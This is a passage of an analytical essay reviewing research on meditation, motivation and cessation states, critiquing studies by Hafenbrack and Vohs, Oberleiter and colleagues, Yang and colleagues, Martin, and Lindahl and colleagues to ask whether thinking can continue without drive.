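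Hafenbrack and Vohs combined the two answers into one motivation score, which was on average 0.46 standard deviations lower among the meditators (d = 0.46). The average meditator was less motivated than about 68% of the comparison group. The experiment did not measure performance.

The other experiments varied the task, the meditation and the people. The table gives each performance score for the meditators first, then the comparison group's.

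| Task | People | Motivation after meditation (d) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams, rated only | 109 | −0.46 | Not measured |
| Editing cover letters, up to 30 minutes | 148 | −0.34 | Quality 4.55 and 4.41 out of 7 |
| Anagrams, 5 minutes | 199 | −0.39 | 3.13 and 2.39 solved |
| Copying text, 2 minutes | 90 | −0.47 | 56.1 and 53.5 words, minus errors |
| Thinking of uses for a brick, 2 minutes | 99 | Not measured | 5.87 and 6.26 uses |

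Young working adults in France received the cover letters. Some read in the instructions that other people had found the task enjoyable, and the rest read the opposite. Meditation lowered motivation by about the same amount in both groups.

In the five-minute anagram experiment, the meditators attended to sensations in different parts of the body, while the others read news stories or wrote about their past month. Motivation was again lower after meditation, so the earlier results probably weren't caused by mind-wandering raising people's motivation. The meditators also solved more anagrams, such as turning "Monday" into "dynamo". Hafenbrack and Vohs give this result little weight because they hadn't predicted it and it didn't appear in their other experiments.

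The text was a software company's privacy policy, and the fastest quarter of typists entered a draw for three $10 bonuses. Motivation was lower after meditation, even though the meditation lasted only eight minutes and typists could win a bonus.

Hafenbrack and Vohs then combined these results with those of their unreported experiments. Across six experiments with 745 people, meditation lowered motivation by 0.276 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.126 to 0.426. This interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Across 14 experiments with 1,588 people, performance was 0.074 standard deviations higher after meditation, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.177.

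Including the unreported experiments lowers the estimated effect on motivation. The three reported experiments in that pool had effects of 0.34 to 0.47, so the other three must have averaged about 0.1. Brazão (2019), in *One-Session Mindfulness Meditation Interventions*, a thesis that Hafenbrack supervised, describes how small samples and flexible analysis can produce false positives in psychology, and discusses registering study plans in advance as a remedy. The pooled effect is small, and it is a better guide than the result of any single experiment.

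### Why performance might hold up

Hafenbrack and Vohs propose that meditation affects performance in two opposing ways. In one, it draws attention away from the future, and people who aren't anticipating anything feel less energy for the next task. In the copying experiment, meditators reported thinking less about the future (1.90 on a five-point scale, against 2.71) and feeling less alert and active (2.69 against 3.08). The drop in motivation may come more from feeling calm than from ignoring the future. In the five-minute anagram experiment, lower arousal alone could statistically account for nearly all of the drop, while the proposed route, in which thinking less about the future lowers arousal, accounted for about a tenth.

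Meditation may also help performance by easing worries. In the brick experiment, meditators felt more detached from their problems and obligations. People who felt more detached reported better concentration, and those who reported better concentration thought of more uses. After statistical adjustment for detachment and concentration, the meditators thought of about 0.9 fewer uses than the comparison group, compared with 0.4 fewer before the adjustment, although chance could still explain the gap (p = 0.088).

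If this account is correct, losing drive hurt people's performance, but being less distracted made up for it. The results therefore don't show that people think just as well with less drive. Someone who lost drive without becoming less distracted would perform worse.

The evidence for this account is thin. People described their state of mind only after finishing the task, so doing well may have led them to remember concentrating. Nobody measured motivation in the brick experiment, so no single experiment tested both effects. Another explanation is that performance came to depend less on motivation, as Papies and colleagues' work on mindful observation would suggest.

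### No difference found is not the same as no difference

The copying experiment found no statistically significant difference in performance, but it was too imprecise to show that the groups performed equally. Meditators typed an average of 2.6 more words than the comparison group, after subtracting errors. The reported averages and test result imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 words fewer to 13 words more. So meditation could have reduced output by as much as 15% or increased it by as much as 25%. A 15% reduction would be about 0.32 standard deviations, which is larger than the pooled drop in motivation.

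To show that performance is equal, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If the limit is 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, the pooled interval for performance, −0.029 to 0.177, stays within the lower limit but exceeds the upper one. This is good evidence that a short meditation does little or no harm to performance on tasks like these, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

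But performance on such tasks may barely depend on motivation. If performance fell by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation drop in motivation, the pooled drop in motivation of 0.276 would reduce performance by about 0.055. A loss of that size remains possible, since the interval for performance in the experiments that measured both runs from −0.065 to 0.244.

The time limits also hid any loss of persistence. Suppose two people each solve one anagram every two minutes, but the first is willing to work for 12 minutes and the second, after meditating, for only 8. When the software moves everyone on after five minutes, both have solved two. If they could stop when they liked, the first would solve six and the second four. The people editing cover letters had more freedom to decide when to stop, but technical faults lost the work of 41 of them.

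The experimenters also chose the tasks and paid people to take part, so nobody had to start anything unprompted or recover from a serious setback. The results fit Christiano's suggestion that a person can have a skill while someone else supplies the goal, much as some brain-injured patients perform well when asked but start little on their own. The experiments hardly test Soares's claim about long-horizon tasks.

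Hafenbrack and Vohs recognise that workers often have some choice about what to do, and that unmotivated workers may put a task off or avoid it. They add that people become expert at what they choose to spend time on. A lasting drop in motivation could therefore reduce ability over the years, even if it had no effect on a two-minute test.

### People's own goals

Participants had little reason of their own to solve anagrams or copy a privacy policy. Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, classifies motives by how fully people endorse what they are doing. *Autonomous* motivation comes from interest in an activity (intrinsic motivation) or from believing that it is worthwhile (identified motivation). *Controlled* motivation comes from rewards, punishments or inner pressure such as guilt. *Amotivation*, the category closest to a loss of drive, is the lack of any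 intention to act.

Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022), in *No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation*, asked German-speaking adults to name a personal goal that they wanted to achieve within a week. Participants rated their motives for pursuing it, then followed a ten-minute guided meditation or watched a television item about the history of emojis, and rated their motives again. Oberleiter and colleagues combined the ratings into an index:

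index = 2 × intrinsic + identified − external − 2 × amotivation

External motivation means acting for rewards or to avoid punishment. After meditation, the index was higher by d = 0.48, a shift towards autonomous motivation. This figure isn't on the same scale as the first anagram result, which it appears to reverse. The index, which runs from −18 to +18, rose by about 1 point. Dividing that rise by the standard deviation of people's initial ratings, about 5.4, gives an effect of a little under 0.2. The figure of 0.48 is larger because it compares the rise with the much smaller variation that remains once people's first ratings are taken into account.

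The index measures the kind of motivation as well as the amount. Someone who rates intrinsic motivation at 4, identified at 5, external at 4 and amotivation at 2 has an index of 5. If the external rating, which reflects the pull of outside rewards, then drops to 3, the index rises to 6, although no kind of motivation has increased. The separate ratings are therefore more informative than the index.

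| Motive | Change due to meditation (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | +0.47 | 0.06 to 0.89 |
| Intrinsic | +0.28 | −0.14 to 0.69 |
| External | −0.08 | −0.50 to 0.34 |
| Amotivation | −0.29 | −0.71 to 0.13 |

Oberleiter and colleagues conclude that meditation had no practically relevant effect on amotivation. But the estimated fall in amotivation is as large as the estimated rise in intrinsic motivation, and the interval includes a substantial fall. The performance results have the same problem. The interval does make a large increase in amotivation unlikely, so meditation probably didn't make these people much more apathetic about their own goals.

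Heavy dropout weakens even that conclusion. Of the 147 people randomly assigned, 56 left or didn't sit through enough of the recording or video, including 30 of the 73 in the meditation group. The remaining 91 were similar to the others in age and education, but they may have been more motivated or may have found meditation more agreeable. The researchers also asked only about motives, so the results can't show whether anyone worked harder or achieved their goal.

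Smyth and Milyavskaya (2021), in *Mindfully motivated*, asked the same people about personal goals and anagrams. In their first study, 200 people either meditated or listened to a podcast. Motivation for personal goals was higher in the meditation group afterwards, but only because it had fallen in the podcast group. Without ratings from before the recordings, this would have looked like a gain from meditating. Hafenbrack and Vohs took no such ratings, so they can't show how much of the difference between their groups came from the meditators losing motivation.

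In the second study, with 120 people, motivation for personal goals rose after meditation and was still higher than in the podcast group 20 minutes later. Motivation for the anagrams didn't change. In a statement from Carleton University (2021), Smyth said the benefit seemed to depend partly on how meaningful and engaging people found their goals.

Neither study found that meditation made people less keen to do anagrams. This is only weak evidence against Hafenbrack and Vohs's result. If the true effect equals their pooled estimate of 0.276, a study of 200 people in two equal groups would detect it about half the time, and a study of 120 about a third of the time. Both studies would miss it roughly a third of the time.

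A more recent preprint, *The Impact of a Mindfulness Intervention on Goal Commitment*, reports that 120 adults became more committed to a goal they had chosen after a mindful breathing exercise than after a neutral writing task. But the breathing exercise came with time to reflect on the goal, which could strengthen commitment by itself.

### Less drive, or different motives?

These findings can all be true if a short meditation makes people less willing to do what others ask of them but at least as willing to pursue what they value. Hafenbrack and Vohs similarly suggest that meditating may have helped people notice how little the tasks mattered to them. The cover-letter experiment is only weak evidence against this, because hearing that some people enjoy editing cover letters doesn't make a stranger's job application one of your own goals.

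Larger bodies of evidence support the same conclusion. *Mindfulness and Its Association with Varied Types of Motivation* (Donald, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2020) combined 89 studies with 25,176 people. More mindful people reported more autonomous motivation, less controlled motivation and less amotivation. Studies that taught people mindfulness also found a rise in autonomous motivation, which Oberleiter and colleagues report as d = 0.47 (interval 0.28 to 0.67). Ryan, Donald and Bradshaw (2021) conclude in *Mindfulness and motivation* that mindfulness supports highly autonomous motives but not those that depend on outside control.

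Studies that taught mindfulness support only the rise in autonomous motivation. The links with controlled motivation and amotivation come from comparing people who already differed in mindfulness, so mindfulness could influence motivation, motivation could influence mindfulness, or something else, such as good mental health, could influence both. Experiments are also scarce, and *A meta-analysis of the association between mindfulness and motivation* included only seven intervention studies.

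*The Association Between Mindfulness and Procrastination* (2024) has the same limitation, but it concerns something closer to everyday behaviour. Across 33 studies with 11,817 people, more mindful people procrastinated less (r = −0.38). If mindfulness generally made people reluctant to start things, the correlation should be positive. Part of the correlation may reflect overlapping questions, however. Some mindfulness questionnaires ask how far people act with awareness, so easily distracted people would tend to score low on mindfulness and high on procrastination.

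The experiments also measured different things. Hafenbrack and Vohs asked people how keen they were and how long they would work, while Oberleiter and colleagues asked about their reasons. Someone relaxing after meditation could sincerely say both that a goal is worth pursuing and that they don't feel like getting up. Researchers would need to measure what people do to settle the matter.

*When effort pays off* describes one such measure, the Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task. On each round, a player chooses between pressing a button 30 times with the index finger for a small reward and 100 times with the little finger of the weaker hand for a larger one. The player also sees how likely the reward is. Someone whose drive had fallen should choose the hard option less often, even for a good reward. Researchers don't appear to have tried the task with meditators. To distinguish lower drive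 from changed motives, they would also need to offer rewards that players value on reflection, such as a donation to charity.

If meditation mainly changes which goals motivate people, studies of meditators don't show how well people think with little drive. The anagram solvers may have had their usual drive but less interest in anagrams.

### People who have meditated for years

The effects of a single session are also weak evidence about the effects of years of practice. Hafenbrack and Vohs leave open whether long-term meditators lose motivation after meditating. The practice may improve their health and so make them more motivated in general. They may also meditate whenever they feel stressed, and lose interest in their work for a while each time.

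Oberleiter and colleagues found that the rise in autonomous motivation depended on how mindful people already were. The rise was large (d = 1.13) for people one standard deviation below average in everyday mindfulness but did not appear (d = −0.16) for people one standard deviation above. Practised meditators tend to be in the upper range, so ten more minutes of meditation may do little for their motivation.

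Tests of attention give some indication of whether meditators' abilities hold up. In the attentional blink task, people try to spot two targets in a rapid stream of items. They often miss the second if it appears within half a second of the first, apparently because they are still processing the first. *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)* describes an experiment by Slagter and colleagues in which people missed fewer second targets after three months of intensive meditation. Their brains also responded less to the first target, and those with the largest drop in this response generally improved most. They seem to have done better by putting less effort into the first target, which suggests that less mental effort can sometimes improve performance.

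A later study found no such advantage. *Experienced Meditators Show Multifaceted Attention-Related Differences in Neural Activity* (Bailey, Baell and colleagues, 2023) compared experienced meditators with people who didn't meditate on a version of the task. *Mindfulness meditation skills do not affect attentional blink task performance, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that the test detected no difference in accuracy between the groups, although some patterns of brain activity differed. The result gives no sign that years of meditation had damaged attention. But spotting targets in a stream is a small part of general cognition, and the comparison can't show what the meditators' attention was like before they started.

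Equal scores are also hard to interpret without a measure of how hard people tried, and *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* points out that researchers rarely control for this. If experienced meditators try less hard than other people and score the same, they may have more ability than their scores suggest. If they try just as hard, their drive isn't reduced during the test, so equal scores can't show that people keep their ability when drive falls.

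## Cessation: meditation states with no reported experience

Tests of meditators reveal little about thinking without drive if the meditators still have most of their drive. Some practitioners report afterwards that they entered a state, called cessation, in which all experience stopped, including every desire. A few say they can enter this state deliberately and choose in advance how long it will last. But cessation may not be an example of thinking without drive, because practitioners also report having had no thoughts or perceptions during it.

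### From intention to afterglow

A brief cessation lasts a few seconds at most. It can happen unplanned during deep meditation, often in insight practice, where the meditator watches each sensation and thought come and go. Afterwards, the meditator notices a gap in experience and often feels unusually clear-headed. Experienced practitioners can't bring on a cessation at will, but some can create conditions that make one likely.

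Theravada Buddhist texts call the deliberate, extended kind *nirodha samapatti*, the attainment of cessation. One text compares a monk in this state with a corpse. Neither moves, speaks or thinks, but the monk's body is still warm and alive. According to the texts, noise and pain can't wake him.

*Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional route to extended cessation. The meditator first masters insight practice and all eight jhanas, and learns to leave each jhana at a time chosen beforehand. Some people practice this by choosing how many minutes to sit and then checking how close they came. The meditator next sets an intention to stay in cessation for a chosen number of hours or days. The recommended limit in the texts is six days, or seven at most, because a longer stay could harm the body. The meditator then passes through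 the jhanas, each with less in it than the one before, until experience stops.

Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, asked three practitioners what the state is usually like for them. The practitioners said that inner speech, bodily sensation and feeling stop as they enter. When they come out, they are awake but not aware of anything in particular. They don't feel separate from their surroundings, and no memories of their own lives come to mind. Thought returns first for two of the men, followed by bodily sensation and then inner speech. All three then find sights and sounds intensely vivid, feel a strong and lasting peace, and are inclined to be alone.

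### Thirty-seven gaps in one man's experience

Most of the evidence on brief cessations comes from Daniel Ingram, an American meditation teacher. For *Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation "cessation" experiences using EEG spectral analysis*, Chowdhury, van Lutterveld and colleagues (2023) recorded the electrical activity of his brain in 29 sessions over four months. Ingram reported 69 cessations and graded each one after the session. The researchers analysed 37 of the 46 he gave the top grade, leaving out those too close to another cessation or to the start or end of a recording.

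The researchers marked the time of each cessation by the large involuntary eye blink that accompanied it. In one session, Ingram also pressed a button after each of seven cessations. He typically pressed it 3.6 seconds after the blink began, so the cessations must have been short.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured the strength of alpha waves, which repeat about ten times a second and are strongest when a person rests with closed eyes. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation "Cessation" Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely alpha waves at different points on the scalp were synchronized. *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events* (van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues, 2026) measured how long patterns in the signal persist. Random noise scores 0.5 on its scale, and the score rises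 towards 1 as the patterns last longer. Many neuroscientists think a brain that scores near 1 is close to a critical point between order and disorder, where it processes information best.

| Measure | Before the cessation | After the cessation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of alpha waves | Fell over about 40 seconds | Lowest at first, then recovered |
| Coordination of alpha waves | Fell over the last 21 seconds | Recovered over about 40 seconds |
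| Persistence of patterns | Rose over the last 11 seconds | Stayed high for about 24 seconds |

The second and third analyses found no such trends in 27 stretches of the same sessions well away from any cessation. So something regular was happening in Ingram's brain around the moments he identified. But all three papers use the same 37 events, so they don't confirm one another.

The first two also probably leave out most or all of each cessation, because the blink swamped the signal and the researchers discarded about three seconds on either side of it. In the 2026 paper, they tried to subtract the blink instead and succeeded for 29 events. The persistence score fell from 0.86 to 0.81 in the two seconds around the start of the cessation and then rose to 0.96, though these figures depend on how accurately the blink was subtracted.

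It is also unclear whether the changes are related to losing consciousness. The anaesthetics propofol and ketamine reduce the coordination of alpha waves. But alpha waves also weaken when people look at something or imagine it vividly, and Ingram sometimes sees rotating objects or moving landscapes just before a cessation. The waves weakened steadily at the back of his head, over the areas that handle vision, so part of the change may reflect what he was seeing. The persistence score isn't specific to unconsciousness either. It rises under anaesthesia, but psychedelic drugs also seem to bring the brain closer to the critical point, and people who take them still have experiences.

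Ingram co-authored all three papers, was their only participant, and judged which events counted. He has also written a book about these attainments and heads a charity that has funded the research programme behind the studies, as van Lutterveld and colleagues disclose. His amount of practice is uncertain too. Chowdhury and colleagues put it at 23,110 hours, based on an hour a day for 26 years plus a year of retreat at 14 hours a day, but those figures add up to about 14,600.

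Evidence from people other than Ingram is sparse and doesn't match his well. Chowdhury and colleagues describe an earlier study of six cessations in two meditators. It found more coordination among brain waves much faster than alpha, but no change in the alpha range, where Ingram's recordings changed most. *Can enlightenment be traced to specific neural correlates, cognition, or behavior?* (Davis and Vago, 2013) mentions two experienced meditators who reported a cessation during an fMRI scan. Activity at the very front of the brain rose sharply, which Davis and Vago regard as a possible marker of cessation in one system of training.

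Davis and Vago add that Buddhist teachers don't accept such reports at face value, but consider how the student has practised, how they describe the event and how they behave later. Closely related schools in Burma also disagree about which states are genuine awakening and which are only deep concentration. A researcher who relies on practitioners' own ratings therefore uses a weaker check than many teachers would.

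### Fifteen minutes in the scanner

Extended cessation lasts long enough to scan. Yang and colleagues, from the group that had scanned 20 jhana practitioners, studied three men aged 32, 46 and 66. Their estimated meditation experience was at least 15,000, 9,000 and 35,000 hours respectively. The 46-year-old had done his 9,000 hours in a little over four years, or about six hours a day.

Each man lay in a 7-tesla scanner for three runs of about 15 minutes, after setting an intention to stay in cessation for that long. He pressed a button as he began to enter the state and again after coming out. The researchers discarded the first and last minutes between the presses, in case he was conscious then. For comparison, the men did the same two tasks as the jhana practitioners, silently recalling the past week and counting down.

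Yang and colleagues again measured *regional homogeneity*, or how closely activity is synchronised between neighbouring bits of brain tissue. They caution that a higher score doesn't mean a region is more active, although they often describe their results as if it did.

| Region | What it helps with | Homogeneity in cessation |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex and other areas at the back of the brain | Sight and other senses | Higher |
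| A group of brainstem nuclei | Heartbeat, breathing and other bodily functions | Higher |
| Left insula | Feeling the state of the body | Lower |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Judging what things are worth | Lower |
| Hippocampus | Remembering events | Lower |
| Superior colliculus and cuneiform nucleus | Turning towards things and preparing to move | Lower |
| Part of the ventral tegmental area | Motivation, through dopamine | Lower |

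Yang and colleagues suggest that the systems that give perceptions their feeling, meaning and motivational pull disengage during cessation, while the control of basic bodily functions continues. If so, the systems for wanting and remembering quieten at the same time, as the men's descriptions suggest.

The comparison tasks make this hard to establish. Recounting last week's events uses the hippocampus, so a low score there may just mean the men weren't recounting anything. Daydreaming or dozing might produce some of the same differences. The researchers avoided ordinary rest as a comparison because experienced meditators may slip into meditation, and they didn't scan the men asleep.

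Three people is also a very small sample. If homogeneity in a region were equally likely to rise or fall in each man, all three would change in the same direction by chance in a quarter of regions, or about 125 of the 498 that Yang and colleagues examined. In the deeper parts of the brain and the areas that combine information from several senses, some changes in the oldest man went in the opposite direction from those in the other two. He also enters cessation by a different method, so the differences may reflect the method more than the state itself.

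The evidence that the men's experience stopped during these runs is also weak. They pressed the buttons, but the questionnaire asked what cessation is typically like for them, and two of the three answered it only after data collection ended.

The researchers' conclusions have become more cautious. *Endogenous suspension and reset of consciousness* (Yang, Kadambi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, said the findings challenged two leading theories of consciousness and supported a third. The published version says the findings are not a definitive test of any theory. The earlier version also reported higher homogeneity in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region closely involved in reward. That result would complicate the idea that motivation shuts down, but the published paper doesn't list it among its main results.

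Other researchers have measured the complexity of brain signals, meaning how hard they are to compress. A repetitive signal such as ABABABAB is easy to compress. Complexity falls under anaesthesia, but *Neural complexity and extended cessations* (Shinozuka and Sacchet, 2025) reports that in three meditators it was no lower during extended cessation than during mentally engaging tasks. *Neuroelectrophysiological correlates of extended cessation of consciousness in advanced meditators* reports that in five meditators, alpha waves weakened and complexity tended to rise.

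On this measure, the meditators' brains looked more like those of awake people than those of anaesthetised patients. The study of five meditators concludes that a complex brain signal isn't enough for consciousness. But the meditators might have been conscious throughout and formed no memory of it, in which case they would still report afterwards that there was nothing.

### Why wanting and thinking might stop together

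Laukkonen and colleagues explain cessation with a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. The brain also estimates how reliable each signal is, called its *precision*, and gives reliable signals more weight. A meditator who concentrates on the breath gives sensations of breathing high precision, which leaves less for thoughts about tomorrow. Insight practice gives everything about the same low precision, so nothing seems to need a reaction. Deeper practice relaxes even expectations about the next moment. They speculate that cessation occurs when the expectation of being awake disappears too.

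The theory explains a drive such as hunger as a mismatch between the expected state of the body and signals from the stomach and hormones. The brain can't correct this mismatch directly, so it has to get the person to eat, using what it has learned about how eating changes the body. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that bodily needs are disconnected from action in this way during cessation. Planning a meal relies on the same knowledge of cause and effect, so a person who lost the use of it would lose both the plan and the drive to eat.

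The theory gives a reason to expect drive and cognition to fail together, but the evidence for it is slight. In a pilot study of one meditator, Laukkonen and colleagues found that alpha waves were less coordinated during extended cessation than during rest or a nap. This is consistent with parts of the brain communicating less, but it doesn't show that expectations were the cause.

### No separation during the gap

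A person in cessation can't answer questions or do a task, so researchers would have no performance to measure if they tested whether intelligence can temporarily run without drive. If the practitioners' reports are accurate, conscious thinking and wanting both stopped, much as they do under general anaesthetic, so neither state is an example of intelligence without drive.

The reports may also be wrong. Essentia Foundation's *When even awareness stops* (2024) interprets Laukkonen's research as showing only that people stop being aware of their experience, so the experience itself may continue. If thoughts can continue without the person knowing it, wants can too. So if a meditator remembers neither, we can't conclude that thinking continued and wanting stopped.

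Researchers could test for continued mental processing during cessation without asking the meditator to do anything. The brains of some coma patients, for instance, still respond differently to an odd sound in a regular series. Laukkonen and colleagues propose similar tests for cessation. Even a positive result would not show that planning or problem-solving continues, since these are much more complex than noticing an odd sound.

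Cessation suggests that a person can go without felt wanting for a while and come to no obvious harm. In the pilot study, the meditator's breathing and heart rate appeared unchanged for 90 minutes, although practitioners say that the body cools and the heart slows. Breathing and heartbeat continue without anyone wanting them to, as they do every night in sleep, but food and water have to be sought. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the Indian sage Ramana Maharshi, who was reportedly so absorbed in meditation that insects ate away at his body and other people had to put food in his mouth. If the story is true, he depended on other people's drive to survive. The claims about cessations lasting for days come from old texts and practitioners' accounts, and the laboratory recordings described here cover 90 minutes at most.

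The timing of the exit is more surprising. The meditator in the pilot study had intended to stay in cessation for 90 minutes. At about that point, their heart rate rose by ten beats a minute and the first eye movements appeared. Their eyes opened at 104 minutes. The meditator seems to have carried out, while unconscious, a goal they had set while conscious.

One session isn't enough to establish this. Someone who often sits for 90 minutes may stir at about that time from habit, or may stay conscious and keep track of the time. The researchers seem to have known the intended time, so they may have paid more attention to small changes around it. A better test would randomly choose a length, such as 25, 40 or 70 minutes, just before each session, and have someone who doesn't know the chosen length identify the first signs of waking in the recordings.

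Even perfect timing wouldn't show that the person was goal-directed during the gap. An alarm clock rings at the time somebody chose without having a goal of its own. In Soares's sense, a goal-directed system also finds ways around obstacles, and a body can wake after a set time without doing that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how an intention formed beforehand could control how long the state lasts.

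Some practitioners make the stronger claim that they can arrange to come out of cessation if a particular event occurs, such as a fire. To do this, they would have to keep monitoring the world and recognise the event. A researcher could test the claim by agreeing on a sound with the meditator, playing it among many similar ones, and checking whether only that sound ended the cessation. Success would be evidence that perception can serve a goal without any reported wanting, though sleeping parents also wake to their baby's cry, and few people would call that intelligence without drive.

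### What comes back

Cessation could still be informative if drive returns more slowly than thought, or returns changed. Practitioners say that after a cessation they have more energy, worry less about the past and future, and cling less to what they experience. Many describe it as a reset. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a cessation lowers the precision of long-held beliefs about oneself and the world, so that sensory input has more influence.

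Their account predicts that, after a cessation, people should be less susceptible to some visual illusions, lose less time switching between tasks, and do better on puzzles that require seeing a problem in a new way. In 2023, Laukkonen and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tested the reported clarity and openness. The brain-recording studies of Ingram and of Yang and colleagues' three men didn't test reasoning or motivation before and after cessation. Without behavioural data, Yang and colleagues again compared their scans with earlier studies. The scans closely matched studies of attention and planning, as the jhana scans had, but this kind of inference is no more reliable for cessation than for jhana.

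Researchers have studied motivation even less. The men's wish to be alone could mean that they craved company less, or that they had a strong new preference for quiet, which is itself a motive.

It would also be hard to show that cessation had caused a lasting loss of craving. The texts reserve extended cessation for people who have already eradicated sensual desire and aversion. If the texts are right, anyone who can do it had already lost much of their craving. Even if they are wrong, people who reach this stage have spent thousands of hours meditating, which might have changed them. Those hours also suggest that some drive remained. The man who meditated six hours a day for four years was persistently pursuing a distant goal.

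The first minutes after a cessation are the best time to look for reasoning without drive. Two of the men Yang and colleagues studied said that thought returns before bodily sensation and inner speech, so there may be a short period when they can reason but feel little pull towards anything. A researcher could give them unfamiliar problems as soon as they could respond, offer them harder work for a reward they value on reflection, and repeat both tests the next day. They would also need to take the tests after a nap and after a jhana of equal length, since either might leave them calm and reluctant to move. If they solved the problems as well as usual but turned down the harder work only after a cessation, their reasoning would have returned before their drive.

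## Which goals remain when craving is said to end

Some meditators say their craving has largely ended, and that the change has lasted years rather than minutes. Yet they still get up, go to work and look after their children. They may be pursuing the same goals as before with less distress, or they may have acquired new ones. They may also be acting out of habit and to meet other people's expectations, with little drive of their own.

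### Years of calm

Martin's interviews are the largest collection of such reports. He searched books and public documents for people who described a lasting change, wrote to them, and asked them to suggest others. Participants had to belong to a community that accepted their claims. Of those who stated their sex, 78% were men, although women made up about 40% of his contact list. This method finds people who answer letters and will talk to a stranger for most of a day, so it probably missed anyone whose drive had collapsed.

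About 95% of the participants fell into four groups, which Martin calls locations on a continuum.

| Location | Reported emotion | Reported sense of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good and bad, but the bad passes quickly | Present |
| 2 | Increasingly positive | Fading, often with a feeling that one choice is right |
| 3 | One constant mixture of love, joy and compassion | Present |
| 4 | Typically none | Absent |

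Most people were in Location 1 and few in Location 4, so the reports of life without emotion or choice come from a small minority.

People in every group felt that life was fundamentally all right, though their circumstances had generally not improved. Those who had worried about politics or global warming often remained concerned. People also kept their hobbies, their political views and their tastes in food and clothes. Many expected to have to explain the change to their colleagues and were puzzled when nobody at work noticed it.

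This sounds like the same goals with less distress, as does the way men in the first two groups described reacting to dangerous drivers. They might still swear and make a rude gesture when a car cut them off, but they calmed down within 90 seconds, whereas they once would have stayed angry much longer. Many people in Location 2 also made decisions differently, following their feeling of the right choice even when it made no logical sense or broke social conventions.

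Colleagues may also have noticed nothing because less had changed than the participants believed. The bereaved doctor told Martin that he was at peace, but his girlfriend saw clear signs of stress in him. Martin followed up two other participants who were going through hard times, and they had also missed signs of their own stress. Three out of three is suggestive, but if only half of such people were unaware of their stress, all three would still be unaware one time in eight.

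The doctor's case also shows how easily an observer could misread the evidence. His appetite and sex drive had fallen. Someone who knew only that he claimed to be awakened might have attributed this to awakening, but grief was the more likely cause.

Other evidence suggests that meditators can misjudge their own condition. A prepublication draft of Martin's paper describes private yoga sessions in which participants proved much less aware of their bodies than they thought. Some participants took months or years to notice their transformation. In a 2014 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, people who had received three days of meditation coaching reported less stress after a hostile interview than people who hadn't, but they had more cortisol, a stress hormone. They may really have felt calmer while their bodies worked harder.

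The change can also end. Martin came across 17 people who said they had lost it after a year or more, nine of them during a period of extreme stress. One woman had lived with it for five years when her father died, her son fell gravely ill and her husband left her. She said she had felt her usual calm until the day it disappeared. If her account is right, she could not tell from how she felt that the calm was about to end.

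Martin has a stake in the subject beyond research because he and his colleagues designed and run a course called 45 Days to Awakening, according to Life Itself's *A Scientific Approach to Awakening and Fundamental Wellbeing*. He gave his participants standard questionnaires on personality and wellbeing but didn't publish the results, which he considered unexceptional. Independent researchers would need to repeat the work before anyone relied on it heavily.

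### When meditation goes badly

In *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) looked for people Martin's method was likely to miss. They interviewed Western Buddhists who had run into difficulties they attributed to meditation, and analysed 60 of the interviews, 20 each from the Theravada, Zen and Tibetan traditions. Sixty percent of these practitioners taught meditation, and 43% had practised for more than 10,000 hours. The researchers also interviewed 32 teachers and clinicians about problems they had seen in others.

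They asked open questions, sorted the answers into 59 kinds of experience, and grouped three of these as changes in motivation.

| Reported change | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|
| Different motivation or goals | 78% |
| More or less effort or striving in meditation | 42% |
| Loss of pleasure in activities, or of the will to pursue goals | 18% |

Even in a group chosen because its members had difficulties, about four times as many people reported a change in their motives as reported losing pleasure or will. The categories overlap, so someone could have lost one goal, gained another and felt listless in between. The figures for effort also combine people who found that meditation became effortless, which they generally liked, with people who strove harder and became agitated.

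The 18%, or about 11 people, come closest to a real loss of drive. Their loss often came with trouble at work or in relationships, which is evidence against the idea that people function just as well without drive. But many people in the study had several problems at once. Across the whole group, 62% reported changes in sleep, 57% depression or grief, and 33% changes in abilities such as concentration and memory. Any of these could make a person both less motivated and worse at a job.

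The difficulties typically lasted between one and three years, and 17% of the group spent time in hospital because of them. However, Lindahl and colleagues selected people who had had such experiences, so, as *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* points out, the study can't show how common such experiences are among meditators. People also mentioned only what seemed important to them, so someone who had quietly stopped caring about a career might not have brought it up.

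The two studies may partly describe the same condition under different names. Martin's Location 4 is an absence of emotion that people value, and 17% of Lindahl and colleagues' participants reported flattened emotions or detachment. Clinicians told some of Martin's participants who sought professional help that their descriptions resembled dissociation, except that the experience was pleasant. Press coverage of the research into meditation difficulties describes a parent who stopped feeling anything for their two young children but still got them ready, kissed them and put them to bed. The parent said it was like being dead. A person in Location 4 might describe the same evening as life simply unfolding. The children get to bed in both cases, so we can infer little about how goal-directed the parent is from how the parent feels.

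### Motivation that goes and comes back

Kaj Sotala, whose essays on Buddhist psychology distinguish craving from other motives, describes a man who reached stream entry, traditionally the first stage of awakening. The man's first thought was that he didn't know how he would ever decide what to do next. He sat still until he was tired, then went to bed. He seems to have spent several years doing very little and not minding. Eventually he developed new motives, and he now keeps himself busy.

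Sotala experienced something milder without any awakening. For part of his life, anxiety drove most of what he did. When he removed its source, he no longer knew how to spend his time, because nearly all his habits had served to keep the anxiety away. He expects the same to happen to people who have always motivated themselves with guilt when they lose that guilt, because a healthier motive takes time to develop.

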